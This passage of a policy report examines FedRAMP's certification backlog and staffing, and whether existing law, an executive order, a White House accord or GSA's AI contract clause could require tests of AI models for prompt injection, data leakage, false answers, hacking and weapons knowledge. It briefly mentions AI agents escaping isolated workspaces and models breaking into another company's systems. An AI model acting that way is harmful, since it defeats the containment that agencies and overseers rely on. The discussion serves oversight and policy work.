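| Homeland Security | 7 | $12,000 to $378,000 |
| Health and Human Services | 18 of 37 | About $69,000 on average for 16, and $16,000 for two |
| Small Business Administration | 2 | About $18,000 |
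| Treasury | 5 of 9 | $205,000 to $706,000 |
| Veterans Affairs | 27 | About $380,000 |
| Labor | None | Did not track costs |

Much of this variation may come from how agencies calculated their costs. Homeland Security and the Treasury included the cost of approving their own systems that used the cloud service, which other agencies left out. Veterans Affairs multiplied average hours by an average labor rate and applied the result to all 27 services.

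Eight providers estimated that they had each spent between $300,000 and $3.7 million. One put its cost at about $367,000 but counted only its assessor's fees. A small business reported $3 million, but that also covered staff, contractors and infrastructure changes, so its assessment may not have cost more than the other provider's.

OMB had never told agencies which sponsorship costs to track. GAO recommended that it do so, because otherwise nobody could tell whether reforms were saving money. FedRAMP later decided not to make assessors report their prices, which left part of that problem unsolved.

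GAO grouped the participants' complaints into six challenges:

- Responses were slow. Five providers described problems such as delayed reviews by agencies, FedRAMP or the Joint Authorization Board, and one said the board ignored its requests for updates for several months.
- Providers weren't ready. Four agencies said some companies didn't understand the process, had incomplete documents or lacked support from their own management.
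- Agencies lacked resources. Five of the six said they were short of the money, staff or time needed to sponsor a service.
- The technical and process requirements were demanding. Eight providers said meeting them took a lot of time and money, often because they had built their products for commercial customers and had to re-engineer them.
- Sponsors were hard to find. Four providers said so, and reported that some agencies wanted to use a service without taking on the cost of sponsoring it.
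- Assessors caused problems for three providers. Two of them said assessors interpreted the same requirements inconsistently.

These answers help explain why adding reviewers at FedRAMP could not remove every delay. An agency with too few security staff might refuse to sponsor a service or take months to examine it. An incomplete file would then create more work for FedRAMP's reviewers.

GAO also recommended that OMB finish its new FedRAMP policy and that GSA set a timetable for guidance on encryption requirements. GSA agreed to its part, and OMB did not comment. Nextgov's *GSA, OMB lag on FedRAMP improvements, GAO finds* reported that Representative Gerry Connolly, a supporter of the FedRAMP Authorization Act, said GAO's study described the program before the law had taken full effect. In July 2024, two weeks before OMB issued the policy, Connolly still complained that the program was in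 limbo.

### What cleared the queue

By December 2024, FedRAMP had decided to prioritize the backlog over almost everything else, and it moved nearly its entire staff onto the reviews. The FedRAMP Board also let staff change the purpose of the final review from trying to eliminate all risk to checking whether agencies had the information they needed to decide for themselves.

This meant relying more on the work of assessors and sponsors. A reviewer could therefore accept a known weakness if it was clearly explained in the file, whereas earlier reviewers might have spent months asking the provider to fix it.

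New leadership probably helped too. Pete Waterman had recently become director when the Trump administration appointed new leaders at GSA and told the program to show significant progress within six months. Most of the certifications came during those months, but the decision to clear the backlog came before the change of administration, so it is hard to separate the effect of that decision from the effect of the new administration.

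GSA announced in July 2025 that its modernization effort had led to 20x and, "as a result", had cut authorization times to about five weeks. FedRAMP's own account gives 20x a smaller role. Its staff had started working on the backlog months before GSA announced 20x, and 20x had produced only four pilot certifications by July. Automation had not cleared the backlog either, since FedRAMP acknowledged that years of promises of automation had failed.

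### Fewer people and narrower reviews

FedRAMP did this with much less money. Its supplementary funds from the American Rescue Plan, the 2021 pandemic relief law, had run out. Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025) reported that the budget fell from $22 million to $11 million in fiscal 2025, with $10 million allocated for the next year, pending approval by Congress.

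The program also lost about 50 people during fiscal 2025. It was down to 20 in July, which suggests that it began the year with around 70. By September it had recovered to 28, and Waterman was aiming for 43. FedRAMP was certifying more than twice as many services even though, by July, it had less than a third of its former staff.

Moving people from other projects would explain some of the increase. But with so many departures, FedRAMP probably also spent less time on each file. The Board also deliberately reduced what the final review required. The evidence is fairly strong that FedRAMP's own checks became less thorough.

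It is much less clear whether the certified services were less secure. If an agency and a competent assessor had already examined a file properly, a third full examination would have repeated much of their work. Coalfire welcomed FedRAMP "stepping out of the way", but it is an assessor and benefits when the program relies more on assessors.

GAO's earlier findings weaken this argument, because they showed problems with the agencies and assessors FedRAMP now relied on more. Most of the agencies GAO surveyed lacked the resources to sponsor services, and some providers found assessors inconsistent. FedRAMP also approved Microsoft's GCC High that December, but the long dispute over it, which Dudley and Burke investigated, is weak evidence of how FedRAMP handled ordinary applications.

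A better test would compare services approved before and after the change by the serious flaws found in them after certification. Knowing how often FedRAMP rejected or returned files would also help. Its published totals for fiscal 2025 cover submissions, certifications and meetings, but not rejections or flaws found after certification.

### A new queue in the 20x pilot

The first 20x pilot soon had a backlog of its own. Anyone could submit a service between May 30 and August 18, 2025, and FedRAMP had reviewed only half of the 26 complete packages when the pilot ended in September. The government shutdown then kept FedRAMP staff from meeting with providers from October 1 to November 13.

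FedRAMP blamed the delay on unexpected demand and said the shutdown had made it worse. When the government reopened, every provider with an unfinished review had been waiting at least 12 weeks, while FedRAMP was reviewing Rev5 files in under 30 days.

The backlog built up partly because the pilot had no sponsors to screen packages before they reached FedRAMP. Providers now waited for FedRAMP's review rather than for a sponsor, and nobody had counted the time they spent looking for one.

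The packages also varied widely, with FedRAMP calling some extremely good and others "terribly confusing". At least 12 of the 13 providers it had finished reviewing received pilot certifications, so the half it had not finished may have included more of the difficult cases.

FedRAMP controlled demand in the second pilot by limiting who could enter. Eligible companies first had to present their plans. FedRAMP accepted three companies for the first group and planned to accept up to seven for the second (FedRAMP, 2025). According to FedRAMP, the first group received certifications on March 6, 2026, and six more providers had them by April 27, with others still pending.

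The limits kept the workload manageable, but they make the two pilots hard to compare. Companies that were ineligible or that FedRAMP turned away still had to wait, but FedRAMP didn't count them in a queue.

The second pilot also showed that reviews went faster when the provider gave prompt access to its evidence, organized its data consistently and defined what would count as a failure. They also went faster when the assessor had reviewed the code behind the automated checks and put its comments next to the provider's results.

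### Waits and hiring in 2026

FedRAMP now aims to make an initial decision on every application within 30 days, but doesn't guarantee it. FedRAMP's *Getting Certified* explains that the 30 days exclude any time staff spend waiting for the provider. The initial decision may also be a rejection. A provider could therefore wait several months for certification even if FedRAMP meets its target.

There are few completed 20x cases to compare with the target. FedRAMP announced Perplexity's full Class C certification nine weeks after opening regular applications for that class, so Perplexity probably waited nine weeks at most. But Perplexity had already been through a pilot with help from FedRAMP's staff, so a newcomer might take longer.

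Demand has grown quickly since the rules opened 20x to everyone. In July, FedRAMP received nearly 30 forms from providers seeking a Marketplace listing. Will reported nearly 100 products in the 20x process by early November. Many of them may still have been at the preparation stage, so the figure suggests how many files may arrive for review rather than how many were waiting.

In August, FedRAMP also opened two temporary Rev5 routes for providers that had been stuck before the final review. One is for those that lost their sponsor, and the other is for those that had passed the old readiness check but not gone further.

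The Marketplace has grown more slowly since FedRAMP cleared the backlog. It listed 557 certified services in November 2026, about 60 more than the roughly 500 implied by the totals for September 2025. FedRAMP may have certified more than 60 new services, since some older ones may have left. Much of the record total for fiscal 2025 came from the backlog, so FedRAMP could not repeat that part of the increase. In June 2026, FedRAMP said that incremental changes to its operations had helped but were not enough.

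Staffing remains a problem. FedRAMP entered fiscal 2026 under a federal hiring freeze, with nearly ten full-time positions open and slightly fewer vacancies on its only contract. It called its ability to hire and keep qualified people the "single biggest risk" to the program.

In May 2026, FedRAMP began recruiting for the FedRAMP Cybersecurity Service, whose engineers spend two years reviewing services, improving guidance and helping agencies. FedRAMP's *Public Preview of the Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) announced four senior posts first, with less senior ones to follow. After their two years, engineers can move to a private company, another agency or another job at FedRAMP. This may attract people who don't want a long government career, but FedRAMP will have to keep replacing reviewers soon after training them. FedRAMP also kept a group of fellows from the US Digital Corps, a government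 program for people early in their technology careers.

That summer, GSA placed FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, on leave after he wrote on LinkedIn that federal hiring was "terribly broken" and criticized how it favored veterans. His leave began on July 31, three days before Class A applications were due to open. Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave* that Waterman returned in the last week of August, just before Class B and C applications opened.

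## Does existing law allow model testing to be a condition of certification?

FedRAMP could probably use its current powers to require AI providers to test for prompt injection and data leakage as a condition of certification. It probably could not refuse certification on the grounds that a model can supply too much information about pathogens, and most tests of accuracy would also be hard to justify. These conclusions rest mainly on the wording of the FedRAMP Authorization Act and of M-24-15, OMB's 2024 memo, because courts have had little chance to interpret the Act, which is less than four years old.

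### What the Act lets officials require

In *Title 44* of the U.S. Code, Congress told GSA to provide a "standardized, reusable approach to security assessment and authorization" for cloud services that process agencies' unclassified information. That wording limits most of the powers that follow it. GSA sets the criteria for certification and grants it, but the criteria must be consistent with OMB's guidance. GSA may also take "such other actions as the Administrator may determine necessary to carry out FedRAMP", but those actions must serve a security program. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so GSA could not count on a court accepting a very broad idea of security.

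The FedRAMP Board's own power covers "requirements and guidelines for security authorizations". OMB can assign the Board further duties if GSA agrees. OMB can also give FedRAMP new responsibilities, but only to speed up agencies' adoption of secure cloud services.

One phrase in the Act covers more than security, but it better supports an OMB instruction to agencies than a condition of certification. The U.S. Code requires agencies to promote cloud services that meet FedRAMP's security requirements "and other risk-based performance requirements" that OMB sets in consultation with Homeland Security. A supporter of model testing could argue that accuracy is a matter of performance and that inaccuracy is a risk. But Congress listed these requirements separately from FedRAMP's own, and it told agencies to promote services that meet them without telling GSA to reject services that don't.

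M-24-15 defines FedRAMP's purpose narrowly but allows it a range of methods. OMB calls FedRAMP a security program, directs it to check confidentiality, integrity and availability, and says that a certification doesn't endorse the product. It also allows expert-led red team assessments at any point during or after the certification process, and encourages the FedRAMP Director to draw on technical expertise from across the government, which could include CAISI's. The Board can approve a special review of a certified service, in which a group of federal experts reports on what the provider must change to keep its certification. FedRAMP could use such a review if a chatbot's new model turned out to be easy to hijack.

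### The presumption of adequacy

The presumption that a certified service's security file is adequate would give a FedRAMP test much of its value. If the file included a prompt injection test, a second agency would normally have to rely on that test instead of commissioning another. OMB keeps the presumption in force only while the provider meets its ongoing obligations, so a provider required to test each new model could lose the presumption if it stopped testing.

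The presumption covers security, so agencies remain free to examine other things. An agency that wants to know whether a chatbot misstates benefits rules can run its own test without having to show a "demonstrable need," as it would for extra security requirements under the Act. But existing law gives agencies no shared result to rely on when a test concerns something other than security.

### The Act expires in December 2027

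Congress enacted the FedRAMP Authorization Act on December 23, 2022, and set its repeal for December 23, 2027. MeriTalk gives the deadline as the end of fiscal year 2027, which would be September 30, but the date in the statute controls.

A renewal was still being drafted in July 2026, when Representative James Walkinshaw described bipartisan work on it in the House Oversight Committee. Walkinshaw wanted Congress to look at FedRAMP's staffing, the step from certification to agency ATOs, and a legal duty for the program office to consult industry regularly. None of these topics involves model testing, though he also suggested changing the statute to keep up with rapidly evolving technology.

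FedRAMP would not necessarily close if Congress missed the date. The Act, as published in FedRAMP (2022), preserves OMB's and Homeland Security's older powers over agencies' information security, and the program ran for eleven years on an OMB memo alone. But the statutory presumption would lapse, along with GSA's duty to take public comments. OMB could restate both in a memo, though with less force. A testing condition adopted in 2027 under the Act alone might need a new legal basis within months.

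### Which tests count as security?

The Act takes its definitions from the parts of Title 44 that govern federal information. Title 44 defines information security as protecting information and systems from unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction to provide integrity, confidentiality and availability. The case for each kind of model test depends on how well the test fits that definition.

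Testing for prompt injection fits easily within existing law. An attacker who uses prompt injection to read claimants' files has obtained federal records without authorization, and it makes no legal difference that the weak point was a model rather than a login page. NIST's role in setting standards also supports such testing, because its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a catalog of attacks on AI systems, covers prompt injection and the security violations it can cause. OMB has also told FedRAMP to choose controls according to the threats that matter most.

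FedRAMP already certifies services with disclosed flaws, so it could lawfully require a provider to run the test and file the results, and it could probably refuse a service that failed badly. A provider might object that any passing score would be arbitrary because no known defense stops every prompt injection. That is a good reason to be careful about the score, but it doesn't remove the power to require the test.

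**Data leakage** is just as strong a case when the data belongs to an agency, because a model that repeats the data to strangers breaches its confidentiality. The case is weaker when a chatbot repeats a private person's address from a public web page. That person may have a privacy complaint, but the government never held the data. FedRAMP could require a leakage test for federal data, and in practice the same test would often find both kinds of leak.

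**False answers** are the hardest to classify. The argument for including them starts with Title 44, which defines integrity as guarding against "improper" modification of information. "Improper" is arguably broader than "unauthorized", so it could cover a false entry by a chatbot that had permission to edit the file. OMB also lists errors of omission and commission as examples of threats to federal systems, along with hostile attacks and natural disasters.

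However, integrity in information security has usually meant that data stays as its owner left it, whether or not it was true. A wrong date typed into a spreadsheet is not a security flaw in the spreadsheet. If integrity included truth, FedRAMP would also have to judge the accuracy of tax calculators and translation tools. It has never done so, and in its 2024 draft plan for AI services it said it was not judging quality.

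The more cautious reading is probably right for most chatbots. A general accuracy test for a chatbot that drafts letters, for example, is probably outside the Act. But FedRAMP could require tests of AI agents that change agency records without a person checking each change, because an agent's wrong output directly alters federal data.

FedRAMP can certainly ask whether an AI agent could break out of its isolated workspace and reach another agency's files, because that concerns the security of the service. It is less clear whether FedRAMP can ask how skilled the model is at attacking other people's systems.

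The best argument that existing law allows this rests on another borrowed definition, that of "authorization to operate" (ATO), which the Act takes from OMB's Circular A-130, the government's general policy on managing information. Under the circular, the official who signs an ATO accepts risk to the agency and its assets, and also to individuals, "other organizations, and the Nation". The Act describes a certification file as the essential information an agency can use in deciding whether to sign. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an official could reasonably consider results from hacking tests essential before letting such a model act on the agency's network.

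A skeptic would answer that the circular ties this decision to security and privacy controls, and that the risk to the nation is the harm that follows when a federal system, such as air traffic control, fails or someone breaks into it. A rule that made providers file existing hacking-test results would be defensible on this wording, but one that refused certification above a certain score would be much more exposed to a lawsuit.

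Tests for **weapons knowledge** have the weakest basis in existing law, because a model's weapons knowledge endangers no federal records. Refusing to certify a model would also do little to reduce the danger if anyone can use it on the public internet. A NIST standard for these tests would not give the FedRAMP Board authority to require them, because the rule that the Board's requirements be consistent with NIST's standards only limits the Board. OMB describes NIST's role in FedRAMP as setting standards for the security and privacy of information in federal systems. A guideline on biological weapons from CAISI, which is part of NIST, would address a different subject. A condition requiring these tests would need another source of law.

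### Four routes

| Route | Who acts | What it could probably add | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP rule change | GSA and the FedRAMP Board | Tests for prompt injection and leakage, and perhaps filing of existing hacking results | Must concern security and follow OMB's memo |
| OMB memo | OMB, consulting GSA and Homeland Security | The same tests before a model change, plus instructions to agencies about accuracy | Can't give FedRAMP powers that Congress didn't |
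| Executive order | The president | A condition on AI products that agencies buy | Needs a link to economy and efficiency in purchasing |
| Statute | Congress | Any of the tests, including those for weapons knowledge | Needs votes and time |

A rule change would be the simplest route for security tests. GSA must invite public comment before it issues directives that directly affect providers or agencies. In January 2026, FedRAMP released six requests for comment, which it described as the last proposals needed to complete its modernization (FedRAMP, 2026), and it published the Consolidated Rules in June. A testing rule might therefore take about half a year. FedRAMP can also drop a proposal after receiving comments, as it did with its proposal on assessors' prices.

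Timing is the harder problem for a rule change. OMB told FedRAMP that providers should generally be able to deploy changes to a certified service without advance approval. "Generally" leaves room for exceptions, but requiring every new AI model to be tested before deployment would look more like a reversal of that guidance. GSA's criteria have to follow OMB's guidance, so OMB would probably have to amend its memo first. FedRAMP could avoid the conflict by requiring the provider to run the test itself and file the result when it makes the change.

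OMB could amend the memo fairly quickly, since the Act's public comment duty falls on GSA. OMB can also give agencies instructions about AI under other laws. In April 2025, it told them to test AI before using it for high-impact purposes, such as decisions that affect people's rights or safety. It could also tell agencies to use a certified chatbot only if its provider had filed accuracy results, though the certification itself would still be about security. But the next administration can replace any memo, as OMB did with the 2011 memo that created FedRAMP.

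Congress has the most freedom, and it has a reason to revisit the same sections by the end of 2027 because the Act is due to expire. A short amendment could add model evaluation to the Board's duties and settle what "security" means. The Congressional Research Service also points to broader proposals, including H.R. 6356, a civil rights bill that would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment. Such a law could apply to developers whether or not they sell to the government, and it would make a FedRAMP condition less necessary.

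### The limits on purchasing orders

A president could use the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act, to require model testing without waiting for Congress. The act was meant to give the government an "economical and efficient" system for buying goods and services, and it lets the president set policies that the president considers necessary for that purpose. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington allowed President Carter to require contractors to follow wage and price guidelines. The court looked for a sufficiently close link between the order and economy and efficiency in procurement, and found one because lower inflation among contractors could reduce what the government paid.

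President Biden relied on the same law, the Procurement Act, in September 2021 to require COVID-19 vaccination for contractors' employees. The administration argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, making contracts cheaper and more reliable. Appeals courts mostly disagreed. In *Kentucky v. Biden* (2022), the Sixth Circuit refused to revive the mandate. It read the Act as a law about efficient government purchasing and did not accept that this extended to making contractors' staff healthier. In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit also found that the mandate probably exceeded the president's power.

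The Fifth Circuit reached the same result in *Louisiana v. Biden* (2022) and also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress for measures of great economic or political importance. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023) but vacated that ruling as moot after Biden ended the requirement.

Later cases conflict. The Ninth Circuit rejected a minimum wage for contractors in *Nebraska v. Su* (2024), while the Fifth Circuit upheld the same wage order in *Texas v. Trump* (2025). A company challenging a testing order would therefore have reason to choose its court carefully.

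A requirement to test the product being sold has a stronger legal basis than a vaccine mandate. The government has always been able to specify what it buys, and requiring a chatbot to summarize case files correctly is like requiring a truck's brakes to work. If the chatbot gets deadlines wrong, the agency pays for the software and then pays staff to fix the resulting problems. Accuracy tests therefore fit the Procurement Act best, although they fit poorly in the FedRAMP Act. Tests for prompt injection would also qualify, since prompt injection can lead to expensive data breaches.

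Weapons tests are again more difficult to justify. Their main benefit is public safety, and the government would be using its purchases to influence a company's conduct in the wider market. An administration could argue that it shouldn't depend on a supplier whose product might cause a disaster and then vanish from the market. That argument relies on a weaker link than the one between vaccines and sick days, which three appeals courts found insufficient. An order that applied only to models sold to agencies would stand a better chance in court than one that covered every model a contractor develops.

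### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's June 2, 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up classified hacking benchmarks and voluntary reviews lasting up to 30 days. The benchmarks determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies and can help choose the trusted partners that receive it early.

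The president wanted a lighter process than officials first proposed. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that an earlier draft called for up to 90 days, and that the White House withdrew it in May after Trump reportedly worried that it would hinder American companies competing with China.

Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. Opponents of a FedRAMP condition could cite this clause in good faith. Selling to an agency is a form of distribution, and a company that must pass a test before the sale needs something like preclearance. Because OMB discourages separate government versions of commercial services, a test required for federal customers could also delay the public release.

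Even so, the clause probably doesn't bar a purchasing condition. It provides only that nothing "in this section" authorizes a licensing requirement, so it limits what officials can do under section 3, not their powers under the FedRAMP Authorization Act, the Procurement Act or any other law. Section 5 also expressly protects agencies' existing authority. A purchasing condition differs from a license because a company that refused the test could still sell its model to everyone except federal agencies. And since the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, a provider couldn't win a lawsuit based on the clause alone.

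The clause does mean that officials can't cite section 3 as their authority for compulsory testing, and a GSA administrator who imposed it anyway would be acting against the evident wishes of the president. A requirement is more likely to come about indirectly. Arnold & Porter note that the order doesn't specify what happens to companies that stay out, and warn that voluntary standards may become procurement requirements. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* also suggests that federal contractors may have to take part in practice.

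The government has gotten AI companies to delay or suspend access to models without a formal rule. According to TechTarget, OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 by about two weeks in June at the government's request. The Congressional Research Service says the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities.

### The unpublished framework

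The White House presented the finished framework for these reviews to companies on August 4, 2026. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the meeting, and that those present agreed to the arrangement. The public has not seen the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

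Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes parts of the framework, citing people briefed on it. The framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define state of the art. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. That would leave a gap if FedRAMP only required proof that a model had gone through the framework, because cloud companies also host open models for agencies.

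Secrecy creates a legal problem as well. FedRAMP must let providers comment on a new directive before imposing it, and must publish its requirements on a public website. Providers would find it hard to comment on a rule whose scope depended on a classified threshold and a document most of them had never read. Officials could avoid this problem by having the NSA or CAISI send each provider a short letter confirming that the government had examined its model. FedRAMP would check only for the letter, so the rule would be public even if the tests were not. The rule would still need a security reason, which is easier to find because the order focuses on hacking rather than biology or chemistry.

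### The September accord

Six companies have promised a form of outside checking that FedRAMP could in theory draw on. On September 29, 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee oversee the results. The risks listed in the accord include hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models gaining unintended access to outside systems.

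This goes further than any test FedRAMP could require today, but the accord creates no regulatory requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The text only leaves open the possibility of making its measures law later. Microsoft, Amazon and Perplexity, which all sell AI services to agencies, are not among the six.

FedRAMP could ask signatories to file the part of the auditor's report that covers the security of their government service. It would have good authority to do so, because the request would concern federal data and M-24-15 already encourages FedRAMP to accept outside security assessments. It would have much less authority to demand the chapters on biology, even though the companies have already agreed to have their biology controls checked.

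## Where could a testing condition be placed, and would a contract clause work better?

FedRAMP could attach a testing condition at several points in its process. The most useful point is probably when a provider changes the model inside a certified service, because agencies often receive new models that way. GSA has also written a right to test AI into its own contracts. That clause covers behavior that FedRAMP probably can't regulate, such as false answers, but it doesn't require anyone to run a test.

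### Five places in the process

FedRAMP could add a sixth criterion to its fast lane for AI, requiring a report from CAISI or another outside evaluator on the model the provider plans to offer. The developer would arrange the test before applying, and FedRAMP staff would check that the report existed. This condition would be easy to write but also easy to avoid. A provider without a report would lose only its priority and could still apply through the ordinary 20x route, perhaps waiting a few weeks longer. A provider could also submit a report on its current model, then replace that model a month after certification.

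Under a new Key Security Indicator on prompt injection, the provider would run daily tests and report the results in its Security Decision Record, and an independent assessor would check the method. Agencies would see poor results, but the provider wouldn't automatically lose its certification unless FedRAMP set a maximum failure rate. A dishonest provider could test with stricter settings than its customers get. An assessor could catch this by running new tests through an ordinary agency account. The indicator wouldn't cover services that remain on Rev5, and FedRAMP would have to decide whether to add it to the seven that Class A providers must address.

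A required field in the public Marketplace listing would be a lighter requirement. The provider would have to name each model in the service and say who last tested it, when and for what, or write "not tested" if no one had. FedRAMP wouldn't run or judge any test. A provider might lose sales over an embarrassing answer, but leaving the field blank could lead to a corrective action plan and eventually revocation. FedRAMP enforces that kind of rule well, as its tests of providers' inboxes showed. Some providers would fill the field with an easy test with an impressive name, so FedRAMP would need a list of tests that count, or at least a link to the method. The field couldn't hold classified results, but it could show that a classified test had taken place.

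FedRAMP could also require a test whenever a provider changes its model. The provider would compare the new model with the old one and file both sets of results. It could test for prompt injection and leakage itself and hire an outside evaluator for tests that need specialists. If the new model did much worse, FedRAMP could make the provider keep the old one running for agencies until it fixed the problem, which would be expensive if the provider's commercial customers had already switched to the new model.

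Providers would therefore have a reason to call a new model a minor update, which needs no notice. They choose the category themselves, and a developer can spread a large change over several small releases. FedRAMP would need a trigger that outsiders can check, such as a new model name or version number in the developer's commercial catalog. Developers could then change names less often, though customers who build software on a model want to know which version they are using.

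The last option is a separate CAISI attestation. CAISI would test the model and send a short letter stating the model version, the test date and the subjects tested, and FedRAMP would record the letter without judging the model. A provider without a letter would not be certified under a strict rule, and would have a visible gap in its file under a mild one. A provider could defeat the letter's purpose by having CAISI test a model with one set of tools and then selling it with others. CAISI's capacity is a bigger problem. It had reported just over 40 evaluations by May 2026, while Microsoft alone says it offers agencies more than 1,800 models. A strict rule would have to exempt most of those, and companies would need to know in advance which models were exempt.

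The fast-lane criterion and the CAISI letter would each cover a model that agencies may stop using within months, so neither would achieve much unless a change to the model triggered a new check. The Marketplace field needs no new tests, so it would cost the least and could start first.

### A new model, with and without a test

Suppose a company has a chatbot certified at Class C and releases a new model to the public on a Monday. The model runs on the same servers and handles prompts the same way as the old one, so FedRAMP's rules let the company install it in the chatbot first and give notice within 10 business days. The table compares this with two of the conditions above, the trigger and the CAISI letter. It assumes the company's own tests take a week and CAISI's take 30 days, the longest early-access period in Executive Order 14409. Days in the table are calendar days after the public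 release.

| | Current rules | Provider tests before the switch | CAISI letter before the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Assess the change, switch the model on, send notice | Assess, test, file results, switch on, send notice | Assess, give CAISI the model, CAISI tests it, CAISI sends a letter, file the letter, switch on, send notice |
| Number of steps | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Agencies' wait if testing ends before the release | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days |
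| Agencies' wait if testing starts on release day | 0 days | 7 days | 30 days |
| Latest notice in that case | Day 14 | Day 21 | Day 44 |

The wait depends much more on when testing starts than on the number of steps. A large developer with a CAISI agreement could finish testing before the public release. A small developer without one might wait the full 30 days, plus however long CAISI took to begin. A provider that rents its model from another company couldn't start until that company cooperated.

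Agencies would normally keep using the old model in the meantime, so they would miss improvements but not lose service. The delay would be more serious if the new model fixed a dangerous weakness in the old one, so a testing condition would need an exception for emergencies, like the one in FedRAMP's current rules for changes.

FedRAMP could remove the wait by letting the provider attach its test results to the notice it already sends. The process would then have four steps, but agencies could use the model for two weeks before anyone outside the company saw a result. This is probably acceptable for a chatbot that drafts letters, but harder to accept for an agent that can change benefit records.

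### The GSA AI clause

GSA's contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, went through two public drafts in 2026. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for any AI capabilities. In June, GSA narrowed the clause to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The final version covers chatbots, AI agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature, if government data goes into or comes out of the model. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a law firm's summary, the clause does not apply to a contract if the contractor uses the model only in its internal systems.

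GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its published regulations for a category of contracts before it finishes formal rulemaking. At the end of September, it added the AI clause to memo RGO-2026-01, which it had first issued in January for a wider overhaul of its purchasing rules. According to Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts, may use new language immediately and must use it in new solicitations from the effective date, which was October 19 for the AI clause. They may also add it to existing contracts, but GSA's rules require that the contractor get something in return.

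The clause gives the government a broad right to test. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that officials may run automated tests of a model's truthfulness, bias and safety, look for "unsolicited ideological content", and add any other factors they choose. Truthfulness covers the false answers that FedRAMP leaves out, and because officials can add factors, they could test for almost anything, including hacking. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a commentary written for private buyers, adds that the government may test the version of the product that users receive, and that the contractor must make its best efforts to supply the tools. Testing that version would catch a contractor that showed testers a more careful model than the one it sold.

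The June draft went further by letting the government run its assessments unannounced and without disclosing its benchmarks in advance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Secret benchmarks are harder to train for, but they also make a bad result harder to challenge.

The final text lets the government stop using a model "at any time", whereas the June draft had allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". An agency therefore doesn't have to prove first that the model failed a test. If the government ends the contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor is liable for the cost of shutting the system down, up to 25 percent of the value of the affected order.

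The contractor must also report, within seven calendar days, any material change that makes the model's answers noticeably more biased, less truthful or less competent, or that weakens its safeguards. Zava points out that the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so the report gives no advance warning. A contractor that rarely tests its model will rarely find changes to report.

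The duty covers only changes for the worse. Suppose a new model writes exploits far better than the old one and has the same safeguards. FedRAMP's rules would require the provider to tell agencies that it had added a model, but not that the model was better at hacking. The contractor might have nothing to report under the clause, because the product had improved by most measures.

Before a contractor retires or replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the successor alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. This is the closest the clause comes to requiring a test before a switch, but it doesn't guarantee one. The 30-day period happens to match the CAISI column in the table above. If another company controls the model, the contractor only has to pass on that company's retirement notice within five business days and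 use its best efforts to offer the successor once it is available.

### Open models and industry's objections

The clause distinguishes fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights, from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights but not the training code and data. Its restrictions on foreign origin and control don't have to pass down to fully open models or open-source components. This exception doesn't cover open-weight models, which make up most of the popular downloadable models.

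GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes a complaint shared by companies with different businesses. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, objected to being held responsible for models it doesn't control and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected that the draft would put duties on developers who publish a model and never see government data. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal vendors, said contractors couldn't guarantee a model's neutrality or force its developer to disclose intermediate steps. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, called the duties on open-weight developers unworkable and asked GSA to phase in the clause. BSA, a software trade group, wanted the clause to cover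 only developers of language models and firms that build custom systems for the government.

GSA accepted part of this argument. The final version passes the duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia had proposed. The prime contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause. It must use its best efforts to vet its subcontractors, but it does not have to answer for everything they do.

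The complaint about control is a strong objection to promises about how a model will behave, but a much weaker one to testing. A contractor can let the government test its product without knowing how another company trained the model, and it can switch the model off without controlling how it behaves.

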